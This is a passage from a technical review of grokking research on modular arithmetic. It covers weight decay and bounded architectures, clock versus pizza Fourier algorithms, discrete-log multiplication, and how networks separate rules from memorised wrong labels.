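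Four of the five constrained networks and all five ordinary ones reached 95% held-out accuracy within 20,000 epochs. The median time was 8,785 epochs for the constrained networks and 4,985 for the ordinary ones, a difference that chance could explain. With the optimiser settings meant to reduce the slingshots, only two of the five constrained networks generalised, while all five ordinary ones did. The ordinary networks also had significantly higher accuracy over the last 5,000 epochs with these settings.

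Guerrero concludes that the norm that matters for grokking is outside these attention weights. His results show that a network can generalise when decay does not affect these weights, but not that the weights are irrelevant, since the constrained networks did worse and the constraint came with a different optimiser. In a simpler test, he switched off decay for these weights without constraining them. The network passed 95% at epoch 2,500 but then collapsed and ended at 0.9%. This single run only hints that decay on the attention weights helps keep training stable.

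### Architectures that find the rule sooner

Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, changed the network instead of the training. In his bounded transformer, the list of values that passes from layer to layer always has length 1, and the logits can only lie between −10 and 10. No answer can lead another by more than 20, so the network cannot keep lowering its loss by scaling up. He trained it on 30% of the table for p = 113, with ten seeds per setting:

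| Network | Weight decay | Mean epochs, learning rate 0.0001 | Mean epochs, learning rate 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 1 | 54,160 | 7,800 |
| Bounded transformer | 1 | 2,400 | 1,560 |
| Bounded transformer | 0 | 2,480 | 820 |

All the networks generalised, and in the bounded ones training and test accuracy rose together. The ordinary transformer needed a total decay of about 5 at both learning rates, which suggests that decay determined how quickly it generalised. At the lower learning rate, the bounded transformer with decay needed only 0.24, enough to shrink an otherwise unused weight by about a fifth. Bounding the logits alone did not remove the delay in an ordinary transformer.

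The bounded networks used the same kind of rule, since keeping only five frequencies preserved more than 99% of their accuracy. In Yildirim's control experiment on the S₅ table of rearrangements, bounded networks reached 100% training accuracy but failed to generalise in all 20 runs, while ordinary transformers generalised in 16 of 20. The bounded networks could therefore still memorise thousands of answers, which suggests that Yildirim is wrong to argue that the bounds take away the network's means of memorising. On addition, the bounds probably help by making the wave-based rule quicker to find.

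Yildirim also removed the delay by making attention weight every position equally. In an otherwise ordinary transformer with weight decay, all ten runs reached 100% test accuracy without a long plateau. Equal attention makes it easier to treat 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 alike, so some of this gain may come from mirror pairs. On S₅, where order matters, equal attention did not meaningfully speed up learning.

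### Learning while the loss stays flat

Some of these explanations assume that a network has little left to learn from its training loss once the loss stops falling. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan tested this with an optimiser whose steps have a fixed length. A tiny gradient moves the weights as far as a large one, and when the gradient is exactly zero, only weight decay moves them. They trained networks with one hidden layer at p = 31 and chose the period from step 4,500 to step 12,000 before the runs began.

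In all 20 runs, training accuracy stayed at 100% over this period and the training loss varied by less than 8%. Held-out accuracy nevertheless rose from zero to above 90%. Meanwhile, the share of the hidden neurons' activity that depended only on the sum a + b rose from about 2% to 12%.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also fitted a new output layer to the hidden features at each stage, using only the training pairs. This layer reached 90% held-out accuracy more than 3,000 steps before the network's own output layer did, so the features were already good enough to generalise by then.

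A network may therefore still be learning when its training loss is flat, provided the loss is above zero and the updates do not shrink with it. In one-block transformers, the training loss rose while held-out accuracy approached 100%. Both the transformers and the one-hidden-layer networks were trained with weight decay, and the one-hidden-layer networks also started with a large first layer, so these results do not show what the optimiser could achieve alone.

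### Losing the rule after finding it

Leaving the weights unrestrained lets a network generalise without weight decay, but it can also make the network generalise worse later in training. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* continued training for about 10 million steps. In a network without weight decay that classified handwritten digits, test accuracy peaked at about 1 million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. Weight decay made the drop smaller. The paper reports a similar collapse in a transformer trained on modular addition.

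To look for a cause, the paper shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and compared the result with a matrix of random numbers. Shuffling destroys any pattern in how the weights are arranged, so an unusually strong direction that remains must come from their values. The number of such directions grew as test accuracy fell. Because the check needs no data, this number could serve as a warning sign, but it does not establish what caused the collapse.

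*Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* comes closer to identifying the cause of a different failure, in which training accuracy also falls. It took five transformers and swapped parts between the versions just before and just after the update at which each failed. The old output layer still worked with the new features, but the new output layer did worse even with the old features. Fitting a fresh output layer at selected failed checkpoints restored held-out accuracy to between 98% and 100%, so those networks had kept most of the information needed for modular addition.

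The paper links these failures to rounding. On each training pair, the gradients for all the logits should add up to zero, because raising the probability of one answer lowers the others. Near zero loss, 32-bit rounding breaks this balance and leaves an error common to all the answers. Correcting the loss calculation from an earlier point in training prevented failure in all five networks up to step 100,000. Correcting it only at the failing update prevented none of the failures, so the damage had evidently built up over many steps. Cutting the learning rate of the hidden layers tenfold after grokking also prevented none of them.

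### Which incentives are enough

No single incentive on this list is necessary for late generalisation. Networks have generalised without weight decay, with a rising norm and from ordinary starting weights, and Yildirim's bounded networks did so without visible slingshots. Change in the network's features comes closest to being a requirement, at least for learning addition from a small part of the table, but the theorem supporting this covers only squared error.

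With enough data, any of several other changes is enough to make a network generalise without weight decay. StableMax allows it to generalise late, while ⊥Grad and the bounded architecture make it generalise with little or no delay. All three prevent the network from bringing its loss to zero just by scaling up its logits, or make this take much longer. Weight decay has a similar effect, which may be why it works so reliably. The bounded architecture is sufficient for addition and multiplication but not for S₅, so whether it is sufficient also depends on the task.

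Equal attention and a higher learning rate sped up generalisation in networks that would have generalised anyway. Large starting weights slow it down, because they let a network memorise first, and another pressure then has to undo the memorisation. The effect of slingshots is the least certain. They may help some runs recover from softmax collapse, but nobody has shown that slingshots alone lead a network to learn the rule.

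## Which Fourier solution a network learns, and what changes it

Networks can represent numbers with the same waves but add the numbers differently. The clock algorithm multiplies the two inputs' waves together. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found networks that instead average the waves and then double the angle. The paper calls this the pizza algorithm because the method uses points throughout the circle, not just on its edge.

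### Averaging, then doubling

As in the clock, each number is a point on a circle, and w stands for 2πk/p at frequency k. The pizza algorithm then has three steps:

1. Average the points for a and b. The average is cos(w(a−b)/2) × [cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)], which contains only half the angle of the sum.
2. Double the angle. ReLU neurons can compute absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Subtracting the absolute values of the two coordinates therefore gives roughly |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b)). Turning the axes by 45° and repeating the subtraction gives the matching sine.
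3. Compare the result with the point for each possible answer c, as in the clock.

Since w(a−b)/2 equals πk(a−b)/p, the logit for c is

|cos(πk(a−b)/p)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The absolute value appears because doubling the angle sends opposite points to the same place, so the sign of the average no longer matters.

The approximation in step 2 is off by up to 0.17, but a network can reduce this error by using more neurons. In one plain network that Zhong and colleagues analysed, 44 neurons shared a single frequency, and their combined output was almost exactly a wave at the doubled angle.

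The pizza's logit is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on a−b, which doesn't affect the right answer. Zhong and colleagues prove that any weighted sum of the inputs' waves that treats a and b alike contains the factor cos(w(a−b)/2). They therefore identify the pizza by this pattern in the logits, not by a particular arrangement of neurons.

With p = 59 and frequency 1, the pairs 25 + 25 and 10 + 40 both add up to 50. The factor is 1 for the first pair but only 0.027 for the second, because the difference between 10 and 40 is close to half of 59. The right answer still has the highest score both times, but its lead over 49 and 51 drops from 0.0057 to 0.00015, so a tiny error elsewhere in the network could reverse it. On a 12-hour clock face, the method fails completely for some pairs. The points for 1 and 7 average to the centre of the circle, and so do those for 2 and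 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

Another frequency solves this problem. At frequency 2, the points for 10 and 40 are next to each other, because 2 × 30 is one more than 59, and the factor rises to 0.999. In general, a frequency k is weak for a pair of inputs a and b when k(a−b) mod p is about p/2.

### Telling the pizza from the clock

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers trained on 80% of the table for p = 59. One had ordinary attention. The other had constant attention, which gives both inputs equal weight, so it had no way to multiply waves in the attention layer. Both networks added correctly, but three tests separated them:

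| Test | What it measures | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | Whether changing the code for a affects a logit in the same way as changing the code for b (1 means identical effects) | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | Spread of the right answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b, divided by its spread among all pairs | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Circle isolation | Accuracy when only the three largest circles in the embedding remain | 91.4% | 100% |

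A network that starts by averaging the two codes has a gradient symmetricity near 1, because its neurons receive only their sum. The clock's is lower, because the effect of changing a depends on b. Distance irrelevance is low when the right answer's logit depends mainly on a − b, as it does in the pizza. Zhong and colleagues report typical distance irrelevance of 0 to 0.4 for the pizza and 0.4 to 1 for the clock.

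With a single circle isolated, the constant-attention network answered 32.8% of all pairs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between a and b. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

When the tests disagree, Zhong and colleagues take low distance irrelevance as decisive evidence for the pizza algorithm and use symmetric gradients to rule out the clock. This order matters because a pizza network can produce logits that look like a clock's. Yip and colleagues also used constant attention, but the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in their main network's logits, compared with 86% for the pizza formula.

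They traced this to a second, weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. The average of two points at frequency 2k already has the angle w(a+b), so it needs no doubling. It adds a term to the logit proportional to

−cos(w(a−b)) × cos(w(a+b−c))

When a and b are nearly opposite at frequency k, cos(w(a−b)) is close to −1, so this term raises the right answer's logit where the pizza is weak. The combined logits depend less on a − b and so look more like the clock's. When Yip and colleagues kept only the part of the logits that comes from the absolute value in ReLU, the pizza fit better instead, at 99% compared with 85% for the clock.

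Zhong and colleagues found the same kind of repair and called it an accompanying pizza. In their finished network, removing the accompanying circles lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. In a network stopped after 600 epochs, removing one such circle lowered it from 99.7% to 97.9%. They suggest that these circles help early in training and that weight decay later prunes them. Zhong and colleagues used a weight decay of 2. Yip and colleagues used 0.01, which may be why the repair remained strong enough in their networks to disguise the pizza.

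### Attention strength and width

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers that mixed constant and ordinary attention, to find the attention rate at which one algorithm replaces the other. A rate of 0 means constant attention, and a rate of 1 means ordinary attention. The transformers had widths from 32 to 512 and random rates between 0 and 1.

Networks with low attention rates learned the pizza, and those with high rates learned the clock. The switch between them was fairly sharp and came at a higher rate in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to width letting the layers of weights and neurons do more, while each attention share is still a single number. Following this trend, they trained transformers of width 1,024 with ordinary attention and, after several tries, got one that used the pizza.

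Some networks near the boundary may use the clock method at some frequencies and the pizza method at others. The method can also change during training. One network with ordinary attention showed a pizza-like pattern in its logits early on, but the pattern gradually disappeared.

Among plain networks without attention, those that added the two codes before any other processing were more pizza-like with two hidden layers than with one. When networks joined the codes end to end instead, the right answer's logit depended much less on a − b, and fewer of the networks formed circles.

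The map of attention rate and width covers only a minority of the trained networks. Zhong and colleagues kept only networks whose embeddings formed nearly perfect circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and they left most of these for later study. Because the filter requires each of the embedding's four main directions to be almost a pure wave, it can also exclude networks that use waves but mix two frequencies in one direction.

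### One algorithm behind both?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a more general method, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The ordinary theorem lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

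Waves can sort numbers in a similar way. With modulus 66, a wave at frequency 11 repeats every 6 numbers, so it has the same value at all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 6. Such a set is called a coset. With modulus 67, which is prime, no wave repeats within the table. But 11 × 6 is one short of 67, so a wave at frequency 11 still has nearly equal values at numbers 6 apart. McCracken and colleagues call a run of numbers spaced this way an approximate coset.

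Suppose the right answer modulo 67 is 20. Frequency 11 gives its five highest scores to 8, 14, 20, 26 and 32. Frequency 27 gives its five highest to 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, which are 5 apart because 27 × 5 is one more than 2 × 67. Only 20 is on both lists, so adding the two frequencies' scores separates it from the other numbers.

McCracken and colleagues tested how widely this description applies by training plain networks and transformers with one to four layers. In the first layer, a single frequency described most neurons well. Across many training settings, they could replace the neurons with fitted waves without lowering the network's accuracy. In the deeper layers of transformers, the fit also had to include waves in a + b. With modulus 66, every type of network favoured frequencies that sort the numbers into exact cosets.

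The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose the logits are the sum of m equally strong cosines with randomly chosen frequencies. The right answer then leads every other answer by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > [2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

For δ = 0.156 and ρ = 0.5, this simplifies to m > ln p, where ln p is 4.1 for p = 59 and 4.7 for p = 113. McCracken and colleagues counted frequencies in clocks, pizzas and plain networks over a wide range of prime and composite moduli, and found that the counts grew roughly in proportion to ln p. Other studies found similar numbers. Most of the 151 transformers Yip and colleagues trained at p = 59 had three to five key frequencies, as did the five transformers Nanda and colleagues examined at p = 113.

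The slow growth with p is better evidence for the theory than the match with these numbers, because δ and ρ are free choices. Raising ρ to 0.9, for example, adds 1.6 to the required number. The proof is also rough. It replaces each cosine with a parabola, which McCracken and colleagues acknowledge is a poor approximation far from the peak.

The formula gives a number of frequencies large enough for a clear lead, but it does not explain why training settles on about that many. Networks with one hidden layer and fixed codes for the numbers use every available frequency. Adding a trainable embedding or another hidden layer reduces this to a handful. This difference explains why the two-layer networks of He and colleagues used all 11 frequencies at p = 23, while transformers use only a few. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know what causes the reduction.

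Their central theorem supports a universal algorithm less than it seems to. It states that ReLU neurons driven by waves activate on approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers near each other on the wave's circle. By their own account, any wave-shaped neuron does this, so the evidence for a universal algorithm is mostly evidence that neurons learn waves, although it extends this finding to deeper networks. The shared description is enough to estimate how many frequencies a network needs, but to predict which pairs it will get wrong if some frequencies are removed, one still has to know whether it uses the clock or the pizza.

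### Which frequencies win

A network's key frequencies depend on its random initialisation. Across the 151 transformers that Yip and colleagues studied, the key frequencies were spread roughly evenly over the possible values, so no frequency seems to have a built-in advantage.

In the lottery ticket account of He and colleagues, the frequency with the largest and best aligned starting waves takes over each neuron. Even a small head start matters, because the growth rate itself increases with size. In the simplest case, the phases are aligned and the input wave is √2 times as large as the output wave. If B is the size of the output wave, the growth equations reduce to

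rate of change of B = 2B²

Suppose one frequency's wave starts at size 1.1 and another's at 1. By the time the first reaches 110, the second is only at 10, so a 10% lead has become an elevenfold one. A wave whose phase mismatch is more than 90° shrinks at first, which puts it further behind. The pattern held when He and colleagues tracked waves from many starting sizes and mismatches. After 10,000 steps, the largest waves were those that had started large and well aligned.

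Weight decay of strength λ changes the equation to

rate of change of B = 2B² − λB

A wave then grows only if it starts above λ/2. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang and colleagues derive a similar threshold for whole neurons, which survive only if their fastest frequency would take off within a time proportional to 1/λ. In their experiments, the weights of most neurons shrank towards zero. The few neurons whose weights grew were strongly concentrated on one frequency.

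These equations assume small starting weights and describe only the early part of training. They also treat each neuron separately, so they explain why a neuron settles on one frequency but not why a whole transformer uses only three to five. If hundreds of neurons each settled on a frequency independently, the network should use many more. A transformer may use so few because all its neurons read from the same trainable embedding. Neurons that use the same frequency would then strengthen the same waves in the embedding, and frequencies would compete across the whole network. This is a guess, but it would fit the drop in the number of frequencies that McCracken and colleagues saw when they added an embedding.

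### What data and weight decay change

Weight decay appears to affect how clean the waves are more than how many frequencies a network uses. The transformers that Yip and colleagues trained with a weight decay of 0.01 used about as many frequencies as those Nanda and colleagues trained with a weight decay of 1. The comparison is loose because the networks also differed in modulus, attention and training fraction, and these differences could have cancelled each other out.

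The evidence on cleanness is more direct. Nanda and colleagues found that embeddings were much more concentrated on a few frequencies with weight decay than with dropout. In experiments by He and colleagues, weight decay removed the weaker frequencies within neurons, but they observed this at only one strength of decay and one training fraction. McCracken and colleagues found that secondary frequencies were weaker in wider networks, so a single wave described each neuron better.

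The effect of the training fraction on the spectrum is largely unknown. Zhong, Yip, Wang and their respective colleagues all trained on 80% of the table, so their results cannot show whether a network with less data uses more frequencies, fewer, or less clean ones. Wang and colleagues compared accuracy at four strengths of weight decay, but not the number of frequencies. Zhong and colleagues kept both the training fraction and the weight decay fixed while they varied attention and width, so their results also cannot show whether either one shifts the boundary between clock and pizza.

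An experiment could fill these gaps by varying the training fraction and the weight decay separately, with the same network and seeds. It would need to count frequencies long after each network generalised. It would also need to measure the strength of the secondary waves, because counting only key frequencies could miss the kind of repair Yip and colleagues found.

### An algorithm hidden by the order of the numbers

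All these measurements depend on putting the numbers in the right order before looking for waves. Nguyen (2026) shows in *The Discrete-Log Clock* how much this matters for multiplication modulo 113. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on multiplication use waves at all frequencies, which suggested a more complicated method than the one for addition.

Just as division becomes subtraction when each number is replaced by an exponent, multiplication becomes addition. Modulo 7, the exponents can be those of the powers of 3:

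| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Wave at frequency 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

To multiply 2 by 4, we add their exponents, 2 and 4. The sum is 6, a full turn, which brings the exponent back to 0, so the answer is 1. Ordinary multiplication agrees, since 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. A number's exponent is called its discrete logarithm. A network can therefore multiply by running the clock algorithm on discrete logarithms.

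The wave in the table is smooth in the order of the exponents. In the ordinary order from 1 to 6, its values are 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −1, which do not form a single wave. For any prime modulus, a cosine and sine in the exponent, taken together, have equal strength at every nonzero frequency in the ordinary order. This follows from a standard result in number theory about Gauss sums. A network that used one frequency to multiply would therefore appear to use every nonzero frequency in that order.

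Nguyen trained a transformer on 30% of the multiplication table for p = 113, leaving out zero, with the same design and settings that Nanda and colleagues had used for addition. It memorised the training pairs by about epoch 500 and generalised between epochs 9,000 and 14,000. Nguyen then analysed the same trained weights in both orders:

| Measure | Ordinary order | Order of exponents |
|---|---|---|
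| Gini coefficient of the embedding | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The four key frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56. Frequency 56 is half of 112, the number of possible exponents, so its wave alternates between two values and shows whether an exponent is odd or even. Frequencies 2, 8 and 56 all sort the exponents into exact cosets of the kind McCracken and colleagues describe. However, so do 32 of the 56 available frequencies, so finding this in three of the four key frequencies could easily be chance.

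The multiplication table fixes the order of exponents before training starts, so Nguyen did not find this pattern by searching through possible orders until one looked sparse. Using the powers of another suitable number instead of 3 would only rename the frequencies. Follow-up runs at ten primes from 59 to 113 also gave sparse spectra, with four to seven key frequencies. At p = 113, the network learned this method in about 80% of seeds, but Nguyen does not say what it learned in the rest.

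The evidence is still weaker than for addition, because Nguyen describes the embedding and neurons but does not measure the loss after removing the four frequencies from the logits.

Either a network that multiplies or one that stores its answers could have produced a dense spectrum in the ordinary order. Here the algebra of the task supplied a better order. For a task whose structure nobody knows, there may be no such guide, and failing to find a few strong frequencies is then poor evidence that the network has only memorised.

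## Training on partly wrong labels

On a correctly labelled addition table, the rule and a memorised list of answers give the same training accuracy. Researchers can make the two disagree by replacing some of the training answers with random ones. A network can then fit the whole training set only by memorising the replacements. If 8 + 3 is labelled 40, for example, the rule gives 11 and the list gives 40.

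With half the table for p = 97 and 35% noise, about 1,650 of the 4,704 training pairs have random labels and about 3,050 still follow the rule. Three accuracies identify what the network has learned:

| Outcome | Correctly labelled training pairs | Wrongly labelled pairs, scored against the wrong label | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | Near 100% | About 1% | Near 100% |
| Rule plus stored exceptions | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% |
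| Memorising only | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near guessing |

Scoring the wrongly labelled pairs against their true answers also helps, because it distinguishes a network that corrects a wrong label from one that merely fails to fit it. Mirror pairs can produce some of these corrections. In the example above, about a third of the wrongly labelled pairs have a correctly labelled mirror in the training set, so only a share of corrections much higher than a third suggests that the network has learned the rule.

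### Weight decay can make a network correct its training data

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained two-layer networks with 500 neurons that square their inputs, using squared error. They covered 17 training fractions from 10% to 90% of the table and 19 noise levels from 0% to 90%. With half the table and 35% noise, the outcome depended on weight decay:

| Weight decay | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Outcome |
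|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near 100% | Near 100% | Rule plus stored exceptions |
| 5 | Between 70% and 90% | Near 100% | Rule plus some exceptions |
| 15 | About 65% | 100% | Rule only |
| 20 | Falls to guessing | Falls to guessing | Both lost |

At a decay of 15, the network gave the true answers to the pairs with wrong labels, so it did better on held-out pairs than on its training set. Doshi and colleagues call this "inversion". At the learning rate they used, 0.01, a decay of 15 removes 15% of every parameter at each step, 150 times as much as a decay of 1 at the more usual learning rate of 0.001.

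The regularised networks at first learned the wrong labels along with the rule, reaching high accuracy on both the training set and the held-out pairs. Training accuracy then dropped suddenly as they forgot the wrong labels. With a weight decay of 20, the weights kept shrinking until the networks lost the rule too.

More training data made the networks more robust to noise. With plenty of data, they corrected some wrong labels even without regularisation. With very little data or very high noise, they only memorised. Swaroop's networks with 30% wrong labels probably belong in this last group, since they trained on only 30% of the table.

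The paper counts a run as having stored the wrong labels if its accuracy on the whole training set is 90% or more. At 5% noise, a network that fitted all the correct labels and none of the wrong ones would still score about 95%, so this threshold cannot show whether the wrong labels were stored. Measuring accuracy separately on the correctly and wrongly labelled pairs avoids this problem.

To find where the network stored the wrong labels, the team measured how wave-like each neuron was, meaning how strongly its weights concentrate on single frequencies. Without regularisation, the neurons fell into two groups. Removing neurons one at a time, starting with the least wave-like, lowered accuracy on the wrongly labelled pairs but left held-out accuracy high. Starting with the most wave-like had the opposite effect. On a wrongly labelled pair, the logits peaked at both the true answer and the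 wrong label. The wrong peak was higher without weight decay, about level with the true one at a decay of 5, and heavily suppressed at 15.

Other regularisers worked in these networks too. Dropout reduced the number of memorising neurons, much as weight decay did. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output using its values across a batch of examples, left the memorising neurons in place but reduced their output. In one-layer transformers and three-layer ReLU networks, however, only weight decay made the networks reject all the wrong labels. Cross-entropy also needed much more regularisation than squared error, and only a narrow range of weight-decay values produced inversion.

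### Separating the rule from the exceptions by frequency

*Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) studied cross-entropy in more detail. Liu and Lu trained two-layer ReLU networks with widths from 17 to 4,097 neurons on half the table for p = 113. Each run lasted 200,000 epochs. Their replacement labels were always wrong.

Cross-entropy strongly rewards such a network for storing the exceptions. At 30% noise, a network that follows only the rule minimises its average training loss, at about 2.0, by giving the true answer a probability of 0.7 and splitting the rest equally among the other 112 answers. It can reduce the loss further only by memorising which pairs break the rule.

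The rule remains visible in the data even at much higher noise. At 80% noise, only about 1,277 of the training pairs have correct labels. But the true answer still appears 20% of the time and each wrong answer only 0.7% of the time, so the true answer is 28 times as common as any one wrong answer.

Liu and Lu looked for the rule inside the trained networks with a method they call frequency filtration:

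1. Find the strongest frequency in a neuron's output weights.
2. Keep only that frequency in the output weights and in the two lists of input weights.
3. Do the same for every neuron, and test the resulting network without further training.
4. Build a second network from everything the filter removed.

With 80% label noise, the filtered network reached near-perfect held-out accuracy, although the full network's answers were heavily corrupted. The network built from what the filter removed mainly reproduced the wrong labels and contributed little to held-out accuracy. The full network had therefore learned most of what it needed for addition, but the wrong labels it had memorised also corrupted its answers to unseen pairs.

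Like Swaroop's reconstruction, the filter relies on knowing that waves solve the task, but it supplies less information because it also keeps the wave sizes that the network learned. The two filtered networks do not add up to the original, because applying ReLU to a sum can give a different result from applying it to each part and then adding. For example, ReLU gives 0 for 2 − 3, but applying it to 2 and −3 separately and adding the results gives 2.

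Liu and Lu got similar results with a simpler change. After training, they replaced ReLU with its mirror image, which outputs the absolute value of negative inputs and zero for positive ones. Held-out accuracy stayed the same or improved, while accuracy on the wrong labels fell. ReLU equals half the input plus half the input's absolute value, and the mirror image only flips the sign of the first term. That term cancels across neurons in the wave-based rule, so the rule still works, but the network's memorisation of the wrong labels evidently depended on it.

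The filter also worked on a transformer, though less cleanly. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output weights changed the accuracies as follows:

| | Correctly labelled | Wrong labels | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100% | 100% | 76.8% |
| After filtering | 98.1% | 36.8% | 87.8% |

Selecting whole neurons, as Doshi and colleagues did, improved held-out accuracy much less than filtering did. Liu and Lu conclude that the rule is spread across the network and mixed with the exceptions inside individual neurons. The earlier experiments may have shown a cleaner separation because they used squared error, lower noise and neurons that square their inputs.

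### Noise, width and optimiser

With more wrong labels, networks generalised later and less well, and had fewer strongly wave-like neurons. Increasing the width produced the same double descent that Huang, Hu and colleagues found on correctly labelled tables, with the dip near the width at which a network was just large enough to store all its labels. Stronger weight decay moved the dip to larger widths, so it could make a network of a given size reject the wrong labels instead of storing them.

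The same pattern appeared with AdamW, Adam and Muon, an optimiser that gives all directions in a weight matrix's update roughly equal strength. Stronger weight decay clearly led to earlier generalisation with AdamW and Muon, but not with Adam. This may be because Adam usually adds the decay to the gradient and then rescales both, so the chosen decay has less direct control over how much the weights shrink. Plain SGD was far less reliable. Only one tested combination of learning rate and decay led to noticeable generalisation, and its accuracy was still rising at epoch 200,000. The default setup used a single seed, so small differences between settings mean little.

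A network's design can also prevent it from memorising wrong labels. If a network uses the same input weights for both numbers, it cannot fit wrong labels that differ between mirror pairs, such as (a, b) and (b, a). Liu and Lu found that such networks generalised erratically as width increased. Giving mirror pairs the same wrong label made the networks behave regularly again, and stronger weight decay also helped.

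In the first epochs, accuracy rose sooner on the wrong labels than on the correct ones with every optimiser. Liu and Lu attribute this to a stronger gradient from each wrongly labelled example. The layout of the addition table may explain why that gradient is stronger. Correctly labelled pairs in the same row never share an answer, but a random wrong label often matches the answer of a correctly labelled pair in its row. A network that starts by learning which answers occur with each number would then fit the wrong labels sooner. This would also explain why the gap was larger at low noise, when more of the other labels in the row are correct.

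They report the same order on handwritten digits, but those figures do not show memorising. After one epoch with 5% noise, the network matched 2.86% of the correct labels and 10.87% of the wrong ones. A network that gives the true digit only 2.86% of the time will match a random wrong label about 10.8% of the time by chance, since there are nine other digits.

### A model with rules and facts

Exceptions in language or everyday knowledge are often worth keeping. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) study when a learner can memorise such exceptions and still learn the rule. Each input in their model is a long list of random numbers. The rule multiplies each number by a hidden weight, adds the results, and gives the label +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. A share ε of the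 training examples, called facts, have random labels instead. The generalisation error is the share of new inputs on which the learner disagrees with the rule, and the memorisation error is the share of facts it gets wrong.

A linear learner cannot keep both errors low. If it found the hidden weights exactly, it would get half the facts wrong, because their labels have nothing to do with the rule. A kernel method has more room. Its similarity measure is a function K(ρ), where ρ is close to 0 for two unrelated inputs and 1 for identical ones. For long inputs, only two properties of K matter:

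μ₁² = K′(0)

μ⋆² = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0)

Pairs of different training inputs have ρ near 0, where K is almost a straight line with slope μ₁². This linear part carries information from one example to another, so it learns the rule. The curved part, μ⋆², matters only when the kernel compares an input with itself, so it can store that input's own label.

For squared error, Farné and colleagues derive the penalty λ on parameter size that gives the lowest generalisation error. Their result amounts to

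μ⋆² + λ = μ₁² × [ π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1 ]

unless μ⋆² alone already exceeds the right-hand side, in which case the best λ is practically zero. For new inputs, the curved part acts like extra penalty, so only the sum on the left counts. For facts the two differ, because a penalty leaves them partly unfitted while the curved part helps to store them. A kernel whose μ⋆² equals the right-hand side therefore needs no penalty. It stores every fact and still learns the rule as well as any kernel in this family can with squared error. A kernel with less curvature has to give up some facts to do as well, and one with more curvature stores all the facts but learns the rule less accurately.

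μ⋆² should be 0.94 times μ₁² when 10% of the training examples are facts, and 5.3 times when 50% are. With 10% facts, the loss of accuracy is small. At about 2.2 training examples per input dimension, the best kernel's generalisation error is 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method, which does not have to store the facts.

The kernel falls further behind the best possible method as data grows. Under squared error, halving the kernel's error takes about four times as many examples, while the best possible method needs only twice as many. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any neural network can match that faster rate and also store the facts. Saravanan's *Bayes-Optimal Coexistence via Fact Localizability in Trainable-Feature Decoder-Only Transformers* describes a small transformer that could combine the best predictions with stored facts by representing the rule and the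 remaining information separately. This result concerns what a network can represent, not whether training would find it.

Farné and colleagues also tested networks with learned features on photographs. Cats and dogs had correct labels, while 1,228 pictures of cars had random ones. With random features, the output layer that was best at classifying cats and dogs failed to reproduce many of the car labels. With features from a trained four-layer network, the best output layer reproduced them all. But cars look different from cats and dogs, so the picture itself shows whether the rule applies. Nothing marks the exceptions in a corrupted addition table, which makes them harder to separate from the rule.

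### Competition over individual pairs

When some training labels are wrong, the rule can replace only part of the stored list of answers. Varma and colleagues' theorem that the most efficient circuit takes all the weight does not cover this case, because it assumes that every circuit gives the right training answers. A network that fits every label can still store less by learning the rule. In the example with 35% noise, it would store about 1,650 exceptions instead of 4,704 answers.

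The rule and the list now conflict only on the wrongly labelled pairs. Suppose the rule adds 8 to the logit of the true answer. A stored exception must then add more than 8 to the logit of the wrong answer, whereas without the rule any positive amount would do. A strong rule therefore means that each exception needs larger weights, but it also raises the loss on that pair, so storing the exception reduces the loss by more. Weight decay sets how heavily the larger weights are penalised. This fits the gradual change from storing all the exceptions to some to none as Doshi and colleagues increased weight decay.

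Circuit efficiency therefore still helps to explain the outcome, but the relevant quantity is how much each exception adds to the parameter norm of a network that already has the rule. Varma and colleagues measured memorisation using fully random labels, which cannot show this because networks trained on them have no rule to override. One could measure it by adding wrong labels a few at a time to the training data of a network that has learned modular addition, and recording how much its parameter norm grows.

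## How far the findings carry over to language models

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. This differs from the experiments on modular addition in three ways:

- The small networks had a single task, while a language model learns many at once, and these compete for the same parameters.
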